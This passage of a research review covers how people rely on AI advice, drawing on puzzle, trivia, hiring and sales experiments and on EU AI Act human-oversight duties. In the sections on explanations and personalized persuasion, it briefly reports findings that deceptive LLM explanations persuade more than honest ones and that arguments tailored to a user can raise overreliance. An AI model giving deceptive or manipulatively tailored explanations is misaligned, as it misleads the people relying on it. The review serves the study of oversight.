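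In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many participants would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With access to the chatbot, participants got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Access to a faulty chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged over all puzzles, including those on which people did not consult it.

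These figures also make surrender look less harmful than the word suggests. Access to the chatbot would raise overall accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment it was right about half the time, so people with access got about 51% of answers right, five percentage points more than those without it. Their confidence rose by more, from 65.3% to 77.0%, and did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers happened to be wrong.

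In one further experiment, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told right advice from wrong. In another, the researchers paid participants for right answers and gave them immediate feedback. This raised the share of faulty advice that participants rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they also followed slightly more of the right advice. They still followed more than half of the faulty advice. Because the researchers introduced payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

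### Traits and profiles in the puzzle experiments

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer. However, participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have led them to report more trust.

People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, followed fewer faulty answers in the first experiment. In the second, fluid intelligence did not predict how often people followed advice overall. Both results could be true if people with higher fluid intelligence accept more correct advice and less wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was faulty, but when they did consult it, they were not clearly less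 likely to follow its advice.

Shaw and Nave also sorted participants by how often they consulted the chatbot. "Independents" consulted it on one puzzle at most, and "AI-Users" on two or more. The second experiment had 170 Independents and 315 AI-Users. Without time pressure, AI-Users got 80.0% of puzzles right when the chatbot was accurate and 20.4% when it was faulty. The Independents' accuracy did not clearly depend on the chatbot's, as expected given how little they used it.

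The split reflects real differences between participants. They could use the chatbot on six of the seven puzzles and did so 52% of the time. If everyone had been equally likely to consult it on each puzzle, only about 9% would have consulted it once or never, but 35% did. The two groups had almost the same average score for fluid intelligence, but AI-Users reported more trust in AI.

But the researchers labelled people by how they behaved on the same few puzzles used to measure the results. A person who decides at the start to try the puzzles alone will look like an Independent for the next ten minutes, and may ask a chatbot about everything at work the next day.

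### Expert teams in a question-answering contest

Overreliance was common in the film and puzzle experiments partly because the researchers made the advice wrong so often. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Take the Wheel* that underreliance was more common in a contest with real mixed teams.

The contest had 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in nine teams, and 16 AI agents with accuracies from 30% to 80%. Before each round, each team chose two of the agents as teammates. Some questions were a race to answer first, and an AI could answer for its team unless the team had muted it. On other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' suggestions, and then gave a final answer. The race questions test whether people let an AI act alone, and the others test how people treat its advice.

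On the second kind, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from a correct AI answer (underreliance). In 1.7% of cases, they gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. Underreliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AI teammates repeated the team's wrong answer. Agreement made the players more confident, although it was weak evidence that they were right. When people and AI disagreed, the AIs' stated confidence was almost no help in deciding who was right.

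The players had several advantages over the people in the film experiments. They knew the subject, gave their own answer first, saw two suggestions that could conflict, and could learn which AIs were good. Their share of wrong answers on these questions fell from 28% to 18% over the contest.

Skill at trivia did not guarantee skill at using AI. Strong teams were especially prone to keep a wrong answer that an AI had confirmed. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting AI teammates, and the exception was a strong team that muted them too readily. Nine teams provide only weak evidence. Weaker teams also chose their AI teammates first, so stronger teams may have had worse ones and better reasons to ignore them.

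The teams also treated AI differently depending on the theme of the round, muting between 30% and 100% of their AI teammates. In one match, players demanded that an AI be muted after it answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ. A team could still use a muted AI's suggestions on the other questions. A team that did so was skeptical of the AI's timing in answering, but not necessarily of the accuracy of its suggestions.

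### Human–AI combinations across many experiments

Gor and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone, which is not the usual result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

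The meta-analysis measures differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On this scale, human–AI combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). The second comparison is demanding because the better of the two is identified after the results are known, whereas a company or hospital has to choose in advance.

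| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of these experiments measured the kind of reliance this report covers.

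Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

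We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's if we assume that each question had two options, that errors were independent, and that people kept their answer whenever it matched the AI's. On these assumptions, people judging birds chose correctly in about 86% of disagreements. People judging reviews chose correctly in about 60%, whereas always siding with the AI would have been correct in 69%. The difference between the tasks fits the suggestion, though two tasks are not enough to establish it.

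A user who tends to keep their own answer would therefore do fairly well on the bird task and badly on the review task.

Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Overall, as in that review, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most studies did not test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked small samples of the agents' work and warn that undetected errors could remain.

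Performance was better in studies where people and AI divided the work, but those studies differed in many other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. Results varied widely in both reviews, so neither average can be used to predict the result at a particular hospital or bank.

Participants may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers in the first review and found that most studies overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative. If people handle advice better once they have seen how it turns out, the type that researchers assign to someone in a short experiment without feedback may reflect how that person behaves as a beginner.

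### Whether types last

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly experience can change reliance. Participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that had argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the earlier conversations.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the record made no reliable difference. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes. When people could see the results, a few conversations were therefore enough to make similar groups look like different types of user.

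People who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, which partly matches Shaw and Nave's findings. Personal traits seem to shift how likely someone is to follow advice, but the adviser's record and the available feedback can shift it much further.

Most of von Felten and colleagues' participants changed type from one AI system to the other, which is the most direct evidence against fixed types. Developers, too, may scrutinise an agent's plans but approve its commands with little checking. The lasting differences among the bail judges were in skill rather than in how readily they followed advice.

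None of the experiments by Liu, Marcoccia, Shaw or Jones and their colleagues tested anyone again in a later session, so they cannot show whether a person's type lasts for weeks. Liu and colleagues gave the same people three tasks, so their data could show whether those who overrelied on the chatbot in one task also did so in the others, but they searched for patterns in each task separately.

A better test could be modelled on research into economic games. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) analysed 1,734 people who had each played at least five different roles, and looked for the single type that best matched each person's choices across all of them. The best match was close for some people and poor for others. The study did not involve AI advice, but it raises the possibility that some users treat advice consistently and others do not.

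A comparable study of reliance would give the same people several tasks and several AI systems, some better than others, and repeat them a month later. It would need to measure separately how often each person followed right and wrong advice, because a person's overall rate of agreement changes whenever the AI's accuracy does. If the rates in the two months had a correlation of 0.3, the first month would account for only 9% of the variance between people in the second. An employer who assigned staff to AI tools by user type would then misjudge many of them.

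## Ways of correcting reliance

Employers may not be able to sort staff reliably by how they treat AI advice, but they can change what staff see and when they see it. Legislators can also require human oversight. A good remedy has to help people tell right advice from wrong, because people who simply follow the AI more also accept more of its mistakes, and those who simply follow it less also reject more of its good advice.

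### Written reasons for a recommendation

Explaining the AI's advice seems an obvious way to correct people's reliance on it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on real applications to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovation. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 proposals on health equity should go on to the next round. The study randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale.

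According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale, while those who did not see it made the same choice 54% of the time. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from the recommendation rather than the rationale.

When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference when the grounds were objective. Experts were as susceptible as other evaluators.

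Adding a rationale to the AI's recommendations did not improve the decisions, which the researchers judged against the opinions of an expert panel. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that evaluators did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not a rationale was included. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version of the paper in which only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. It is therefore uncertain whether recommendations with a rationale were better than no AI help.

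Wright also reports that the rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that the experts would have kept. Nobody knows whether those proposals would have succeeded, so the extra rejections are errors only by the experts' standard.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) studies people who know something the AI does not, using a task with known answers. The 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. After studying ten past decisions, they judged each of 40 candidates twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned money for each correct answer.

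For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most towards the right answer. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, and others also saw a brief or extensive account of its reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
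|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did. But those who saw its reasoning adjusted less, and so gained less from what they knew. Shortening the reasoning made little difference.

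The loss was two to three points, and part of it may be due to a better start. The AI was the better judge of the first 20 candidates, and participants who saw its extensive reasoning agreed with it two points more often on those candidates. This early advantage could explain at most about two of the 3.2 points they lost compared with the group that saw no reasoning.

Chen and colleagues note that experts might respond differently from online participants. A doctor may be more confident in their private knowledge, but may also be more convinced by an explanation in medical language.

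### Why an explanation can persuade without informing

An explanation helps people judge advice only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing rationale for 90% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing rationale then gives the reader no information about whether the recommendation is right, because the chance is still 80%. If the AI wrote convincing rationales for only 45% of its wrong recommendations, a convincing one would raise that chance to 89%, and an unconvincing one would lower it to 42%.

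Language models can write fluent reasons for wrong answers. Lane and colleagues point out that a model generates its rationale by the same process as its recommendation, so the rationale is not a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In an experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, 2025).

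In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) varied how persuasive a model's explanations were. They found evidence that explanations made people rely on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. People's decisions were not meaningfully more accurate than when they saw only the AI's prediction.

People can check an AI's explanation against the facts, but checking takes effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking an AI's summary and explanation of a passage was as hard as doing the reading task, and people accepted the AI's decision instead. Explanations may therefore be most useful when checking them is much easier than solving the problem, as with a completed sudoku.

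This may be why rationales swayed the MIT Solve evaluators on subjective criteria but not on objective ones. An evaluator can look up the size of a market but has no similar way to check whether an idea is novel. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had a rationale. They may have been checking more carefully, or they may have already disagreed with the AI and been looking for arguments.

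Explanations can also make people reject advice without improving their judgment. ScienceBlog describes an experiment in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted words related to gender rather than relevant to the task, but their overrides were no more accurate.

### Information that helps people judge advice

Telling people what an algorithm leaves out seems more promising. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people tended to average their own forecast with an algorithm's, whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. Suppose software predicts 100 sales and a manager predicts 140. Averaging gives 120 either way, but the forecast should stay near 140 if the manager knows about a local festival that the software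 doesn't account for, and should be near 100 if the manager has no extra information.

Participants who were told which inputs the algorithm used became better at judging when to depart from it. Chen and colleagues gave all their participants such information, which may be why agreement fell in every group once the extra rating appeared. Showing the AI's reasoning then partly reversed that fall.

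Signs that a particular recommendation may be wrong can also help, as the traffic light did for physicians. In a field experiment on loan applications, described in the same introduction, people added more value when they used contradictions in an algorithm's output to override flawed recommendations.

Stating the AI's confidence could serve the same purpose, but the evidence is mixed. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes after reading a fluent explanation and 37.5% after seeing the AI's estimated chance of being right. But in the revised paper, the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly miss statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers conclude that no single strategy works everywhere.

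### Making people think first

Designers can also change when people see the advice. They can make users answer first, wait before the advice appears, or ask for it. These designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, give users a chance to form their own view, as some of the pilots did unprompted.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs meant to make people think more carefully about an AI's advice. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people a recommendation and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

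That dislike is understandable, because people use an AI partly to save effort and these designs make them do much of the work anyway. If the AI is usually right, most of that work will seem wasted. Short delays also add up over a day, as they do when developers read every permission prompt.

Reducing overreliance may not improve decisions, because people may also reject more right advice. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a design lowers the share of its wrong advice that users follow by 12 percentage points. With two options, this adds 2.4 points to joint accuracy. If the share of right advice they follow also falls by three points, this cancels the gain. Answering before seeing the AI's advice seemed to lower accuracy in the image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. Reducing overreliance may still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more harm than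 rejecting right advice.

Answering first also does not stop an AI's explanation from persuading people. All of Chen and colleagues' participants answered alone first, and the interface blocked each decision for five seconds. Those who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with the AI more often. The experiment had no group without these measures, so it cannot show whether they reduced overreliance.

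Cognitive forcing also helps some people more than others. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that it helps people more if they have a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. In the paper's own data, people with a low need for cognition were unlikely to request help when they had to ask for it, so a design meant to prevent overreliance may leave them with no AI help at all.

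### Choosing the help for each person and moment

Buçinca and colleagues therefore built software that chooses what kind of help to give. Their participants picked exercise prescriptions for fictional patients. The software could, for example, show a recommendation with an explanation, show only an explanation, or let the person decide whether to see the advice.

The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people while the software chose the form of help at random. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that learns which actions work best, to find the most useful form of help for each situation, including how certain the AI was and the person's need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking). For instance, the software might withhold a recommendation when the AI is unsure, so that the person doesn't follow a likely mistake.

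They tested the resulting software in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. Participants made significantly more accurate decisions with the version optimised for accuracy than with any other kind of support. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release on the work, adds that in many cases people and AI together did better than either alone, which is unusual.

Part of this benefit may come from responding to the AI's uncertainty rather than to the user's personality. For example, a hospital could assign each case to the doctor or the AI based on the AI's uncertainty, without classifying its doctors by personality.

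To identify which kinds of help worked, the software also needs data on which past decisions were right. It is therefore better suited to routine decisions than to rare strategic ones.

Teaching people proved harder than helping them choose correctly. In the first experiment, participants with a low need for cognition learned significantly more from the software optimised for learning than from the version optimised for accuracy. There was no significant gain for other participants or in any other experiment. A system that produces the best decisions today may therefore leave its users no better prepared to catch its mistakes later.

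### Fitting the work to a person's style

An employer can change how people work with an AI without changing the AI itself. Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, did this in a field experiment with sales experts at a multinational pharmaceutical firm. They classified the experts by cognitive style as adaptors, who broadly prefer to improve on established methods, or innovators, who prefer to try new ones.

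The researchers then tailored work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to each expert's style. They did not tailor the AI system, so the experiment does not show that software should adapt to users' personalities.

Experts whose conditions matched their style sold significantly more, while mismatched experts did worse than both the matched group and a control group. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the mismatch created conflicting or unclear roles. According to login records, matched experts also changed how they used the AI, and this change partly explained their better results. But sales don't measure appropriate reliance, and the experts may have sold more without getting better at spotting wrong advice.

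The poor result for mismatched experts shows the danger of misclassifying people. Suppose a firm raises a person's sales by 4% when it identifies their style correctly and lowers them by 6% when it doesn't. The firm benefits only if it classifies more than 60% of its staff correctly, and guessing between two equally common styles would get only 50% right. Meissner and Keding's advice to balance executive teams by type carries a similar risk.

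Classifying people by how they rely on AI may be more error-prone than classifying them by general cognitive style. Most participants in von Felten and colleagues' study changed reliance type when they switched to a different AI, so a label based on one system could be wrong for the next.

A wrong label could also become harder to correct over time. If software labels an employee as someone who dislikes thinking and always provides the answer, the employee gets little practice and few chances to show that the label is wrong. Software that keeps reassessing users and occasionally tries another form of help would be more likely to detect the error than a single staff questionnaire.

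### Personalized persuasion

Information about users can make advice more persuasive as well as more helpful. Rahman and colleagues had people discuss stocks with an AI and tested two kinds of personalization separately. One matched the AI's speaking style to the user's personality, and the other fitted its arguments to the user's circumstances and values. The recommendation and evidence did not change.

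Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring the arguments roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move further towards the AI's ranking (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). The tailored arguments contained no better evidence about the stocks, so they didn't help participants judge the quality of the recommendation any better.

Participants noticed the personalization and said they felt more influenced, so being aware of it did not prevent the effect. Those who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they rated its advice as less correct. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to sway.

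To correct reliance, an AI adviser can personalize either the form of its help or the arguments it makes, and the risks differ. Buçinca and colleagues' software personalized the form of help, and could withhold an answer when a person was likely to do better without it. An adviser that tailors its arguments to win agreement has no reason to withhold an answer, and a firm that earns money when customers follow its advice could use the same personal information to increase overreliance.

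### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that score loan applicants, screen job candidates or assist judges. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

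The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness is the weakest part of these requirements. An overseer can know about automation bias without knowing which recommendation is wrong. Awareness did not fully protect the people discussing stocks, who knew that the AI had influenced them, or the hiring managers, who knew that it lacked an important rating. Training in how to evaluate AI output did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice either.

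### Whether a duty to oversee creates the ability

Buçinca argues in the press release that the AI Act and similar frameworks assume that adding a person to an algorithm will reduce errors. She warns that human oversight could fail without careful design of how the person and the algorithm interact.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises a related objection. People stay competent to oversee an AI by practising the task themselves, but the AI now does that task. The fall in doctors' detection rates after Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies suggests this risk is real. A law can require a hospital to appoint a competent overseer, but the hospital's use of AI may make one harder to find.

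Overseers also need a reason to check. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Bastani and Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI gets harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a thorough check takes effort worth €1 to the reviewer and always finds any error. If the employer pays only for errors found, the reward for each one must be at least €10 when one recommendation in ten is wrong, and €1,000 when one in a thousand is. Paying for accuracy improved people's use of AI in the film and puzzle experiments, but the AI there was wrong far more often than most workplace systems would be.

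The law can arguably make organisations test whether their oversight works. chatainews' *Human Oversight* (2026) quotes a list of measures that includes testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure and checking whether they have enough time to scrutinise the output. It also recommends training people in how they make decisions, not just in how to use the tool.

Suppose a bank secretly plants 100 wrong recommendations among 900 right ones, with safeguards to keep the planted errors from reaching customers. Its staff reject 45 of the wrong recommendations and 60 of the right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time in ordinary use, these rates imply a joint accuracy of about 91%, which is lower than the AI's alone. But if following wrong advice causes a loss of 100 and rejecting right advice causes a loss of 1, the staff reduce the expected loss per decision from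 5 to about 2.8. The bank needs both rejection rates to know whether the oversight is worth having.

The test would probably overstate somewhat how well staff catch errors, because errors are twice as common in it as in ordinary work and people may become more alert. The bank would still learn more from it than from a record of completed training courses. If staff caught too few errors, the bank could give them more time, change what they see or have them decide some cases without AI to maintain their skills. It could then repeat the test to see whether the change had helped.

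Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an organisation might try to comply with a short course, a warning about automation bias and an override button that staff rarely use. The duty is more likely to improve decisions if regulators ask for test results as well as evidence that a person was in charge.
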